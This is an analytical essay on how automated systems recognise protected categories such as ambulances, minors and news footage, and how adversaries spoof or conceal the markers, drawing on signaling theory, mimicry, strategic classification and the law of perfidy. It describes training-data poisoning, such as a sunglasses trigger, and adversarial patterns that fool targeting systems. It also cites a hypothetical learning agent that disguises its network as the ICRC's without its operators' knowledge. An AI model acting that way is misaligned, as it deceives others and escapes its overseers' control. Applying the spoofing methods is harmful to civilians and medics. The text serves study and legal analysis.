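# Training AI to recognize protected categories that adversaries can fake or hide

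## What it means to spare a category that can be imitated

Some automated systems have to recognize a class of people, places or content to leave it alone or handle it with special care. A weapon must not strike an ambulance. A website must keep children from seeing material meant for adults, and a moderation system that removes gore should leave a surgeon's training video up. All of these systems rely on outward signs, which people can copy or hide.

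*AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (White, Kwik and Velenczei, Lieber Institute, 2026) describes a hypothetical attack that exploits the protection given to medical vehicles. A surveillance system detects a convoy on a contested highway at dusk. The vehicles transmit recognized humanitarian transponder codes (radio signals that identify a vehicle), move like medical evacuations, and have digital signatures that match entries in a register of protected vehicles. The system labels the convoy medical and recommends holding fire. A second system, which controls the weapons, accepts the label and withholds permission to strike. Minutes later the convoy, which consists entirely of unmanned carriers, releases loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area until they find a target), and the defenders take casualties.

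White, Kwik and Velenczei use the case to argue that existing law already forbids the trick. The case is equally useful as a technical example because nothing in it malfunctions. Real medical convoys give off the same kind of signs, and the surveillance system responded to them as its designers intended. The weapons system accepted the resulting label without examining the convoy independently, so the surveillance system's error alone determined how the convoy was treated.

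### Classifiers, scores and thresholds

The surveillance system in this story contains a classifier, a rule that takes what a system can observe about a case and returns a guess about something it cannot observe directly. The chapter *Classification* in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* uses X for the observations, Y for the truth, f for the classifier and Ŷ = f(X) for the guess. For the convoy, X would hold the codes, the movements and the signatures, and Y would be 1 if the vehicles really were medical and 0 if not.

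In most modern systems, nobody writes f by hand. Developers gather observations labeled with the right answers, and a learning algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces those answers and carries over to new cases. As Kwik (2024) explains in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, a developer who wants a system to recognize tanks feeds it hundreds of pictures of tanks and never has to define what a tank looks like. Kwik also points out that developers sometimes give the labeling to people without expertise. This is a problem when the label is a legal one such as "combatant", because the classifier will reproduce any misunderstanding of the law the labelers have.

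The algorithm usually produces a *score*, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that a case belongs to the class. The ideal score is r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of cases with exactly the observations x that are members. But holding fire is a yes-or-no decision, so the designers also pick a *threshold* t, and the classifier labels the case a member whenever r(x) is greater than t.

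Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page for developers, describes a spam filter that gives one email a score of 0.99 and another a score of 0.51. With the threshold at 0.5, both go to the spam folder; at 0.95, only the first does. The designers' choice of threshold changes the result even though the emails and their scores stay the same. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan show that the best threshold for an ideal score is one half if the two possible mistakes are equally bad. If one is worse, the threshold should move. Even a very high score is an estimate from evidence, so a convoy that scores 0.99 may still be full of drones.

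### The category and its markers

A *protected category* is a class of people, places or content that a system must spare or treat with special restraint, such as medical units, civilians, minors or news reports. A *marker* is an observable sign that people or machines use to recognize the category, such as an emblem, a uniform, a face, a transponder code or a stated purpose. The *exemption classifier* is the part of the system that decides whether a case belongs to the category.

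*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) contains an early and very modest exemption classifier. It used Faster R-CNN, a standard program for finding objects in images, to detect the red cross markings on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. The program's output didn't show whether there were patients in the tents.

The law of war separates protected status from the emblem that signals it. Gillard (2026) writes in *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict*, a research paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, that the red cross, red crescent or red crystal on a white ground does not confer protection. Protection comes from the law itself, and the emblem helps the fighting parties see whom the law covers. *Special aspects of the use of the red cross or red crescent emblem*, an article by the International Committee of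 the Red Cross (ICRC), likewise states that "the emblem itself protects nothing." Medical units have no duty to display the emblem, and an unmarked hospital keeps its protection.

A marker can also appear on something that isn't protected. An ambulance that carries ammunition or able-bodied fighters can lose its protection while still displaying the cross. Pharmacies and other businesses put up red crosses they have no right to use, usually without meaning to deceive an army. Gillard classes both as improper use.

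Still, protection would be of little use on a battlefield without recognizable signs. According to the ICRC's casebook on the law of war, care can reach the wounded only if medical personnel form a separate category that never takes part in the fighting and an emblem makes them identifiable. A competent authority, often a ministry of defence or health, is therefore supposed to control the emblem.

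No authority controls the use of other markers, such as the movement pattern of an evacuation convoy, and training does not favor an official sign over an incidental one if both correlate with the right answer in the training examples. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan show that many features, each only weakly related to group membership, can together identify members with high accuracy. Such features are useful when the emblem is out of sight. But they also mean that an exemption classifier may rely on signs that no treaty mentions and its designers have not listed, which makes it hard for the designers to know what an enemy might copy.

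An exemption classifier can make two errors. In a *false exemption*, it treats something outside the category as protected, as happens with the armed convoy. In a *missed exemption*, it treats something inside the category as unprotected, such as an ambulance that then comes under fire. These terms are clearer here than "false positive" and "false negative", whose meanings depend on what the classifier is built to find. Kwik writes about systems that find targets, so for him a civilian mistaken for a fighter is a false positive. In a system built to find civilians, the same error is a false negative, but it is a missed exemption in either system.

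### Who manipulates markers, and why

*Spoofing* means presenting a marker of a protected category to which one does not belong, usually to gain its protection. The convoy does it with radio codes, and soldiers could do it with clothing. Kwik imagines an army that tampers with the enemy system's training data so that the system takes anyone in sunglasses for a civilian, and then gives sunglasses to its own troops. He distinguishes this from a fabric pattern that makes soldiers invisible to the system. Both protect the soldiers, but the fabric works like ordinary camouflage, whereas the sunglasses exploit civilians' protection. That may bring the sunglasses trick closer to perfidy, the crime of killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by inviting and then betraying trust in a legal protection.

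Spoofing may not require a human decision. Kwik and Wiese (2025), in the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?*, consider a software agent that defends a military network and learns by trial and error how to reduce the number of attacks. If past data showed that attackers hit ICRC systems less often, an agent able to set up decoys could disguise its own network as the ICRC's, without instruction and without its operators' knowledge. Kwik and Wiese report no experiment, but each step in their argument relies on abilities that developers want such agents to have.

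*Concealment* means removing, covering or altering a marker so that a classifier fails to recognize a real member of the category. Often the member does this. A fifteen-year-old who wants an adult's account has a strong reason to look older at an age check, because the protection would block the account. Medics have hidden their markers even though they want to keep their protection. Gillard recounts that after a series of Taliban attacks on medical vehicles and personnel, Danish forces in Afghanistan recommended that medical personnel not display the emblem, because they judged medics and patients safer without it. Armies also sometimes leave medical posts unmarked to avoid revealing camouflaged units nearby. Without the markers, an opponent who intends to respect the protection, whether with human gunners or with an exemption classifier, has less information for identifying medics and medical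 posts.

A third party can also conceal someone else's marker, either to get that person harmed or without caring whether they are. In one of Kwik's scenarios, a fighting force hands out harmless-looking bags at a village market. The bags carry a pattern that briefly causes the enemy's automated gun turret to register villagers as targets. The force might want the resulting outrage, which could turn the local population against the enemy and push it to withdraw a whole fleet of otherwise reliable systems. Or the force might be indifferent to the villagers and simply want the enemy to waste ammunition on something other than the force's tanks. The people with the bags remain civilians throughout and don't know that anything about their appearance has changed.

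The same definitions apply to age checks and content moderation. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| | War | Age checks | Content moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected category | Medical units and civilians | Minors | Medical and news material |
| Typical markers | Emblem, clothing, transponder code | Face, voice, stated date of birth | Clinical language, a news outlet's logo, a stated purpose |
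| False exemption | A weapon spares an armed convoy | A site treats an adult as a child | A platform leaves propaganda up as news |
| Missed exemption | A weapon strikes an ambulance | A site treats a child as an adult | A platform removes a guide to cancer screening |
| An outsider fakes a marker | Fighters transmit a medical code | An adult poses as a child to enter a children's forum | A propagandist puts a news banner on a clip |
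| A member hides a marker | Medics cover their emblem | A teenager tries to look older | A health educator replaces clinical terms with slang to avoid a word filter |
| A third party hides someone else's marker | A force makes villagers register as fighters | An adult registers a child as an adult to get around limits on contact | Someone strips the captions from a reporter's footage and then reports it as gore |

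The people trying to cause a given error differ from one setting to another. At an age check, the people the system protects are themselves trying to pass as older and so cause a missed exemption, and friends may help them. An ambulance crew almost never wants that error. A designer who borrows a method from another setting therefore has to ask again who is trying to fool the system and which error they want.

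### Two neighboring problems

Classifiers also make mistakes without an adversary. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) argues that the visibility of the red cross has not kept pace with the sensors on autonomous weapons, so a weapon could fail to recognize a properly marked hospital even if no one has tampered with the marking. Research on attacks usually leaves such failures aside. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines its field as covering deliberate attacks on learning systems and excluding flaws, "such as inaccuracy", that cause failures without an adversary.

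A classifier's scores are reliable only to the extent that later cases resemble its training examples. Suppose that 100 vehicles in a region transmit the medical code and 98 of them are ambulances. A classifier trained on these vehicles, with only the code as input, correctly gives each a score of 0.98. The enemy then fits the same transmitter to 98 trucks. Just under half of the 198 vehicles with the code are now ambulances, but the classifier still gives each one 0.98 because its input is the same. Its accuracy on the original examples is unchanged, but no longer indicates how well it identifies ambulances in the region.

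A single image may not be enough to tell whether an error was accidental or caused by an adversary. Mud on a medic's armlet and a sleeve pulled down over it can look the same on camera. If engineers train the classifier to cope with mud, mud will still obscure armlets in the same ways, but an adversary will look for another way to cause errors.

Discrimination law is the other related field, mainly because it uses similar terms. American writers call race, sex and religion "protected categories", and the United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010 lists nine "protected characteristics", including race, sex, age, disability and religion. Under the Act, a person discriminates directly by treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. A designer who wants to comply will generally try to keep the characteristic from worsening anyone's treatment. The designer of an exemption classifier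 has nearly the opposite job, because membership in the category is supposed to change the outcome.

People also have less reason to fake membership under most of the Act's nine protected characteristics. Everyone has a race and an age, and the Act also protects a lack of religion, so nobody needs to pretend in order to gain the law's general protection. Disability is a partial exception. The Act allows people to treat disabled persons more favourably than others and requires reasonable adjustments for them, so someone can gain from falsely claiming a disability.

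Age is a protected category that people can also fake. An age check treats people differently by age, which is not direct discrimination under the Act if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. That test determines whether a site may treat a fifteen-year-old differently from an adult, but it doesn't help the site establish that the person at the camera is fifteen when that person is trying to pass for twenty.

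## The two errors and the incentive to cheat

A website has to choose what to show even when it can't tell whether the person on camera is fifteen, and a weapon has to fire or hold even when it can't tell whether a convoy is medical. Both systems act on a probability. The best way to act depends on how bad each error would be and how many people are cheating, but how the system acts also affects how many people cheat.

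### When a marker is worth honoring

Let p be the chance that an object with a marker is genuine, M the harm of a missed exemption and F the harm of a false one. A system that honors the marker does harm only if the object is a fake, so its expected harm is (1 − p)F. A system that ignores the marker does harm only if the object is genuine, so its expected harm is pM. Honoring is at least as good when (1 − p)F ≤ pM, which rearranges to

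p ≥ F / (F + M).

Suppose that hitting an ambulance is 20 times as bad as sparing a disguised truck, so M = 20 and F = 1. The threshold is then 1/21, or about 4.8%. Even if 19 out of every 20 marked vehicles were fakes, honoring the marker would still do less harm than ignoring it.

The formula can help a designer choose among settings that the law of war already allows, but the law does not let a commander decide by the formula alone. A real ambulance keeps its protection no matter how many fake ones are on the road. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify a target, and the law has its own presumptions for cases of doubt.

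The threshold varies widely with the harms. The last column shows it as M/F, the number of fakes per genuine object at which honoring is no longer worthwhile.

| M | F | Honor the marker if p is at least | Fakes per genuine object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 20 | 1 | 4.8% | 20 |
| 20 | 5 | 20% | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 95.2% | 0.05 |

With 98 real ambulances in a region, up to 1,960 impostors can be tolerated under the second row, but only four under the last. People will disagree about which row applies. In the Lieber Institute's scenario, the disguised convoy released munitions on the defenders, so F included deaths, and it is hard to say that M was 20 times larger.

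The same calculation applies to concealment. If p is the chance that a person who looks adult is a minor, a site with M = 20 and F = 1 should treat that person as a minor whenever p exceeds 4.8%. This policy would inconvenience many adults.

### Why better recognition can attract more fakes

So far p has been a fixed number. But adversaries choose whether to fake a marker, and they do it when it pays. Let G be the gain from being taken for genuine, b the chance of being believed, K the cost of faking and S the expected penalty, meaning the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. Faking pays when

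bG > K + S.

A recognizer that detects the marker more reliably raises b for everyone who displays it, including impostors. Suppose 100 ambulances work in a region, and 400 armed trucks would each gain 10 units by passing for one. The total cost K + S differs between trucks because some would have to give up more cargo space or take a slower road, and it is spread evenly from 2 to 10 units. Every vehicle meets the weapon once, and the weapon spares those on which it detects the marker and attacks the rest.

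An early version of the recognizer detects the marker 40% of the time, on ambulances and trucks alike. Faking is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 units, and the 100 trucks with total costs below 4 do it. When engineers raise the detection rate to 90%, faking is worth 9 units, and 350 trucks do it.

| | 40% detection | 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks that fake the marker | 100 | 350 |
| p | 50% | 22% |
| Ambulances attacked | 60 | 10 |
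| Disguised trucks spared | 40 | 315 |
| Total harm if M = 20, F = 1 | 1,240 | 515 |
| Total harm if M = 20, F = 5 | 1,400 | 1,775 |

If F is 1, the upgrade is well worth having despite the extra fakes. If F is 5, the upgrade does more harm than good, even though p is still above the 20% threshold and honoring the marker is the better choice for any single vehicle. The formula for a single vehicle leaves out the fakes that a policy attracts. Legal writers call a related worry the "compliance paradox", in which an army that respects protections more reliably gives its enemy more reason to abuse them.

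An upgrade that helps the weapon tell real ambulances from fakes has a very different effect. If the weapon spares 90% of real ambulances and only 30% of fakes, faking is worth 3 units and 50 trucks pose as ambulances. The weapon spares 15 of them, and total harm with F = 5 drops to 275. Much of the theory below concerns what could produce that gap between the rates for real and fake ambulances.

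### Costly signals

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) studies an employer who cannot observe how productive applicants are and has to judge them by characteristics that are visible. Spence distinguishes *indices*, such as age, which people cannot change at will, from *signals*, such as education, which they can acquire with money, time or effort. A signal can separate more productive applicants from less productive ones only if the more productive ones need less money, time or effort to acquire it.

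In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. A quantity y of education costs the first group y and the second y/2, and it makes nobody more productive. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers skip the education if 2 − y* is less than 1, so y* must be above 1. The more productive workers get it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, so y* must be below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, and the employer's belief that education indicates ability keeps being confirmed.

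Red paint costs an army about what it costs a hospital, so by Spence's condition an observer can't use the paint alone to tell them apart. An emblem can still be informative if using it has other drawbacks that fall mainly on impostors. For example, an army that disguises a truck as an ambulance may have to remove its heavy weapons, and only impostors risk punishment for misuse. The theory predicts that an emblem without enforcement will lose its meaning wherever many people would gain from faking it.

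Making the marker expensive can deter impostors, but genuine members may be unable to pay. Spence shows how this happens when education is available only in amounts of one or three units. One unit costs too little to deter the less productive workers, while three units cost the more productive workers more than they gain. A volunteer clinic that can spend only 3 has the same problem if the price must be 11 to deter trucks that gain 10. Cryptographic markers are attractive partly because they can raise the price for impostors alone. Even a signal that works can be wasteful. If the two groups in Spence's example are equally large, everyone earns 1.5 when nobody signals. With signaling, the more productive workers have less than 1.5 left after paying for their education.

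Recent evidence from hiring indicates what happens when a signal that took effort to produce suddenly becomes easy to produce. Workers on the job platform Freelancer.com used to spend time tailoring applications to each job. Galdin and Silbert (2025) found in *Making Talk Cheap* that before AI writing tools spread, an application tailored one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less. Afterward, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. In a simulation that removed the signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

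*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines the platform's launch of its own writing tool. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring a cover letter and getting a callback fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers could not tell the two kinds apart, so honest effort lost value too. They relied more on workers' track records, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages, but they note that relying on track records may favor established workers over newcomers. A new aid organization would face a similar disadvantage if armies stopped trusting emblems and trusted only groups they already knew.

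Spence's model assumes that the employer eventually learns how good each worker is. An army that spares a convoy may never find out what was in it, so its beliefs can stay wrong for a long time. They can also become self-fulfilling. If medics expect the enemy to disregard the emblem, they may cover it up, as Danish forces in Afghanistan recommended. A larger share of the emblems still visible will then be fake, which gives the enemy more reason to disregard them.

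### Mimicry

In Batesian mimicry, a harmless species escapes predators by resembling a dangerous one, called the model. The naturalist Henry Walter Bates described it in butterflies in 1862. Charles Darwin wrote that the mimics are almost always rare while the models "abound in swarms" (Darwin Online).

Mimics tend to stay rare because predators learn from experience. The more often a brightly banded snake turns out to be safe to eat, the less reason a predator has to avoid the next one. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, a review of why populations keep several forms, explains that mimicry works less well as mimics multiply relative to the species they imitate, and that a population can settle into a stable mix of mimics and non-mimics. *Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry maintains colour polymorphism in a sea snake population* (Shine, Brown and Goiran,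 2022) is consistent with this account. It reports that, over 18 years of surveys near Nouméa in New Caledonia, each color form of a harmless sea snake gained more new members in years when it was unusually rare and fewer when it was common.

The quality of a copy matters as well as the number of copies. The venomous eastern coral snake is common in Florida and very rare in North Carolina, and the harmless scarlet kingsnake mimics it in both states. Harper and Pfennig (2007), in *Mimicry on the edge*, put out 300 plasticine snakes in each state: good copies of the coral snake, poor copies and plain brown ones. In North Carolina, good copies received on average 12.5% of the attacks, compared with the third expected by chance, and poor copies received 41%. In Florida, predators attacked good and poor copies equally often, as the theory predicts for places where coral snakes are common, but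 that result rests on nine attacks.

In *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, Pike and Burman (2023) varied the penalty for a mistake instead. Thirty people played a computer game in which they gained points for "attacking" patterned rectangles that were mimics and lost points for attacking the models they imitated. Attacking a model also gave some players a mild electric shock and others only a vibration. The players who risked a shock spared mimics that resembled the models less closely.

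Both experiments agree with the threshold formula. Plentiful models raise p, and a harmful mistake lowers the p at which a predator backs off. In either case, a rough resemblance is enough to deter the predator. So an exemption classifier built to be very careful around ambulances, in a place with many of them, will also spare trucks with badly painted crosses.

The analogy fails in an important respect, because a predator that bites a coral snake suffers for it, whereas a gunner who hits an ambulance does not feel the patients' injuries. The gunner's side suffers only through law, conscience and reputation. If an army counts M as 2 when the full harm is 20, it will hold fire only when p is at least 33%, when the threshold should be 4.8% (with F = 1). Punishing attacks on real ambulances serves the same purpose as the snake's venom by making the attacker suffer for the mistake.

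The two cases also differ in timing. Mimics spread over generations, and predators adjust as the mimics spread. An army can hold back its disguised trucks until the day they matter most, when the estimate of p from all earlier experience is still close to 1.

Some biologists also doubt that mimics must hurt their models. In the simulation reported in *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry*, protection depended on the absolute number of models, and adding mimics often did the models no harm. Experiments that found harm had kept the total amount of prey constant, so every added mimic displaced a model. Instead of attacking or retreating, predators may also taste suspicious prey to find out whether it is defended, according to *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability*. An army can similarly use a checkpoint to inspect people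 before deciding whether to attack.

### Strategic classification

Computer scientists have put the problem in terms of learned classifiers. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number predicts success. Parents who know the rule can improve their child's chances by filling an attic with unread books.

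The paper models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f, which returns +1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". Contestant sees f and may change the true features x into new ones, Δ(x), at a cost c(x, Δ(x)). Jury wants f(Δ(x)) to match the correct answer for the original x. Contestant wants acceptance at the lowest cost. Moving from −1 to +1 gains 2, so Contestant changes the features only if the change costs less than 2. This is the earlier faking condition with the chance of being believed set to 1.

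The main result concerns *separable* costs, which roughly means that every set of features has a score and the cost of changing them is the increase in score. Jury can then do nearly as well as possible by accepting everything above a threshold set high enough to allow for gaming. Suppose that ambulances naturally score above 5, trucks score below 5, and Contestant is willing to raise a score by up to 2. If the threshold is 5, Contestant will get every truck above 3 accepted. If it is 7, no truck will be accepted, but Contestant will still raise an ambulance at 5.5 by the 1.5 it needs. Jury can find a good threshold from a modest number of labeled examples. In tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, the method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were inaccurate. For costs in general, no efficient method can come reliably close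 to the best classifier unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

In the example, the higher bar made no errors, but some of the ambulances had to bear a cost to clear it. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the *social burden* of a classifier as the average cost that people who deserve acceptance would have to bear to get it. The paper proves, for a broad class of costs, that any bar more accurate than one set without accounting for gaming also raises this burden. If costs differ between groups, errors return as well. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) finds that the classifier then admits unqualified candidates who can change their features at low cost and excludes qualified ones who cannot. In a war, it could admit a well-funded army's disguised trucks and exclude a village clinic.

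The original game treats every change of features as a trick. Later work separates gaming from real change. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) define gaming as changing the classifier's answer but not the truth, and improvement as changing both. They prove that designing a classifier that encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause the quality in question. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, use the example of a student who can study, cheat on the test or look up the homework answers. No grading scheme will make the student study if the same effort put into cheating would earn better marks. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) gives a more general condition that some route to improvement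 must be easier than every way of gaming. Other recent work, including *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026), lets the true label change along with the features. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) looks for rules that accept many genuine cases and few false ones when people can both game and improve.

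The distinction between gaming and real change is more useful for some protected categories than others. A truck crew that unloads its weapons and starts to carry only the wounded has made the change the law is meant to encourage. Someone who posts a gory clip can paste "educational" over it, which is gaming, or add a surgeon's explanation, which may make the clip educational. People can't change their real age, so any change they make to their apparent age at an age check is gaming.

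Three other assumptions of the theory also need care. Jury in the original game counts both errors equally, so a designer with M = 20 would need a lower bar. Contestant changes only Contestant's own features, which leaves out villagers whom someone else has made to look like fighters. Jury also moves first and only once. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) stress in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* how much the order of moves matters. A defender who moves second can collect examples of a fixed attack and train against them, but one who moves first has to withstand whatever the attacker later thinks of. Real contests go back and forth, but an army may have no chance to respond once a disguised convoy has reached its lines.

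### Must a cheap marker collapse?

A marker that is easy to fake can still survive, because its collapse depends on several conditions that often don't hold. In a collapse, fakes multiply as long as adversaries benefit from them, until p falls below the threshold and everyone stops honoring the marker.

There may be too few potential impostors to make honoring the marker the wrong choice. In the truck example, if a weapon detects and honors every marker, all 400 trucks adopt it, which makes four fakes per ambulance and a p of 20%. With M = 20 and F = 1, honoring the marker is the better choice until there are 20 fakes per ambulance, and there aren't enough trucks to reach that ratio.

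If F is 10, honoring the marker stops reducing total harm at two fakes per ambulance, but the marker can still survive. As the army honors it less often, faking becomes less attractive and fewer trucks carry fake markers. The two sides can settle at a point where the army honors 60% of markers and 200 trucks carry fakes, much like the stable mixes in biology. But the marker then does very little good. The army attacks 40 ambulances and spares 120 disguised trucks, for a total harm of 2,000, the same as if it ignored the marker and attacked all 100 ambulances.

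Penalties and inspections do better, without making the marker harder to fake. An extra expected penalty of 5 units for each fake cuts the number of fakes to 150 even if the army honors every marker, and p is then 40%, above the 33% required when F = 10. Or the army could stop 70% of marked vehicles at random, look inside, let ambulances through and honor the marker on the rest. An impostor's chance of success falls to 30%, so only 50 trucks try and 15 succeed. No ambulance comes under fire, and total harm is 150 plus the burden of the inspections, including any delay to patients.

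A marker can also stop carrying information while people go on using it. Spence describes a stable outcome in which everyone gets a little education and employers learn nothing from it, but no one skips it because employers would assume that anyone without it was less able. The phrase "for educational purposes" could lose its meaning this way on a video platform if propagandists and surgeons both added it to everything they posted.

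The claim is most plausible where impostors are numerous, faking takes almost no effort or money, penalties are rare and nobody can check. The cover letters came close to meeting these conditions, yet the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by only about half. One deterrent to faking is weaker in war than in nature, because an army that obeys the law can't respond to a wave of fakes by attacking everything with a red cross. Penalties and inspections therefore matter more, but a penalty that comes years later will do little to deter a force that needs the disguise to work only once, and neither will the fear that repeated faking will make the marker useless.

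## Perfidy and the deception of machines

Penalties can deter false markers only where the law forbids them, and the law of war does not forbid them all. The main rules are Articles 37, 38 and 39 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. When states agreed on the text, people rather than software decided whom to spare. Lawyers now disagree about whether Article 37, the ban on perfidy, also covers a false signal that only a machine receives.

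### The ban on perfidy

Article 37 prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. A breach occurs when someone leads an adversary to believe that the law either protects the adversary or obliges the adversary to protect someone else, intends to betray that confidence, and causes a death, injury or capture through the deception.

A soldier who walks out to meet a false flag of truce believes that nobody may shoot, and a gunner who spares a fake ambulance believes that the law forbids firing at it. The treaty's examples of perfidy are feigning surrender, a wish to negotiate, wounds, sickness or civilian status, and feigning protection by using the signs or uniforms of the United Nations or of states outside the conflict. The red cross is not on the list, but using it to lure an enemy into harm fits the general definition.

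*Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict* (Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis, 2015) stresses that the ban covers only certain outcomes of treachery. Soldiers who use the same trick to blow up an empty building do not breach Article 37, and neither does an attacker whose plan fails. If the defenders in the Lieber Institute's scenario had destroyed the disguised convoy before it released its drones, there would have been no perfidy. *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (Corn, 2023) argues for making the attempt an offense too, to strengthen deterrence.

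### Emblems, uniforms, ruses and spies

Article 38 prohibits improper use of the red cross, the red crescent and the other emblems, signs and signals that the treaties provide for. Improper use breaches the article even if it harms no one and deceives no one. An army that paints a red cross on an ammunition truck breaches it even if the army only wants the truck to arrive safely. The article also prohibits misuse of the flag of truce and the emblem of cultural property, but only if the misuse is deliberate.

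Article 39 prohibits armies from ever using the flags, insignia or uniforms of neutral states. It also prohibits them from using the enemy's during an attack, or to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations. Enemy uniforms need a separate rule because they don't usually lead anyone to believe that the wearer is legally protected. A sentry who mistakes a disguised raider for a comrade holds fire out of loyalty, not because the law of war requires it.

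Deception outside these bans is generally a lawful *ruse*. Article 37 lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples, all of which mislead the enemy about something other than legal protection.

A soldier who gathers information in disguise behind enemy lines does not break these rules merely by spying, but loses the right to prisoner-of-war status if captured in the act. Article 39 does not change the existing law of espionage, even for spies in foreign uniforms. This exception does not cover the red cross, so a spy who wears one still breaches Article 38.

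| Conduct | If it leads to killing, injury or capture | If nobody comes to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Covering a tank with branches | Lawful ruse | Lawful ruse |
| Dressing fighters as civilians | Perfidy, if the disguise made the harm possible | No perfidy |
| Putting a red cross on an armed truck | Perfidy and emblem misuse | Emblem misuse |
| Attacking in enemy uniform | Breach of Article 39 | Breach of Article 39 |
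| Gathering information in civilian clothes | Perfidy, if the spy uses the disguise to attack | No breach, but no prisoner-of-war status |

### Whom the rules bind

Additional Protocol I binds only the states that have joined it, and it applies mainly to wars between states. The United States and Israel have not joined, and according to White, Kwik and Velenczei, both dispute how much harm the perfidy rule covers. The legal texts differ most clearly on capture. The Hague Regulations of 1907, which remain in force alongside the Protocol, prohibit only treacherous killing and wounding. The Case Matrix Network points out in a guide that the statute of the International Criminal Court does the same, and reports that it found no international case law on the crime.

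The law on perfidy is less settled for civil wars. The ICRC's study of customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states, treats the ban on perfidy as applying in every armed conflict. The study's summary, Henckaerts's *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law*, marks some other rules as only "arguably" applicable outside wars between states. Henderson and colleagues find that state practice on perfidy in civil wars varies, and that the treaty provisions written for such wars do not mention it. But the International Criminal Court's statute makes treacherous killing a crime in civil wars too. The Supreme Court of Nigeria held in 1972 that rebels must not feign civilian status during military operations, according to the Case Matrix Network's guide.

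The United States also treats perfidy as a crime in such conflicts. Defense One's *The D Brief* (2026) notes that American prosecutors have charged perfidy over the bombing of the destroyer USS Cole. So the states outside the treaty accept some ban on perfidy, and the disagreement is over exactly what it covers.

### Hard cases

Camouflage is lawful, but some camouflage imitates a particular thing. Henderson and colleagues think an army could lawfully build an armed drone that looks like a bird, because birds have no special protection under the law of war. They say the same of a ground robot built like a mule. They propose that the law should require human-shaped robots to wear uniforms, because a robot that passed for a civilian would endanger real civilians. Their examples suggest asking whether the enemy would take the object for something the law protects.

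Fighters in civilian clothes are harder to judge, because they can use the clothes to hide or to attack. A Ukrainian airborne corps alleged in Militarnyi's *Russian Troops Use “Goat” Tactic* that Russian soldiers near Pokrovsk increasingly dress as civilians to avoid Ukrainian targeting. Article 37 applies if a soldier uses the disguise to get close and then shoots, but not if the soldier only slips past a drone, because then the soldier has killed nobody. A Ukrainian officer said in Forces News' *Perfidy in Pokrovsk* that Ukrainian troops may not fire on civilians, but people in civilian clothes join gunfights and damage their positions. Drone operators who learn of either use of the disguise will have reason to distrust civilian clothes, so the distinction in Article 37 only partly protects real civilians.

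The treaty also makes an exception for fighters who cannot distinguish themselves from civilians because of the nature of the hostilities. They do not commit perfidy if they carry their arms openly during the engagement and while the enemy can see them deploying for it. Henderson and colleagues note that lawyers read this as applying only in exceptional circumstances.

Rules on false nationality differ between land and sea. *Russians disguised in AFU uniform attempt to breach defenses in Kupiansk* (Ukrinform) reports an allegation by Ukraine's General Staff that some soldiers in a Russian assault wore uniforms resembling Ukrainian ones. If so, those soldiers breached Article 39, whether or not the uniforms helped. At sea, a warship may approach under a false flag if it raises its own before firing, but it may not pose as a hospital ship or feign distress.

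Rules made for painted signs fit computer networks badly. If a military server poses as a hospital's and the disguise only wards off attacks, nobody is harmed and there is no perfidy. Whether it breaches Article 38 depends on what counts as a sign. Henderson and colleagues discuss a similar trick, in which an army alters the enemy's targeting database so that a headquarters appears as a hospital. They consider this perfidy only if the headquarters directly plans or runs operations to kill, injure or capture the enemy. If it handles only logistics, they doubt that the trick is unlawful unless the database displays the actual emblem. For the same reason, they think that a soldier who wears a false ICRC armband breaks the law, but that one who only claims aloud to be from the ICRC may not.

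Kwik and Wiese consider it plainly prohibited to disguise a military network as a hospital's, but they report disagreement over whether a domain name, an internet address or metadata can be an "indicator" in the legal sense. That question matters more for machines than for people, since a machine may rely on these details to recognize a hospital's server.

### Two disputed operations

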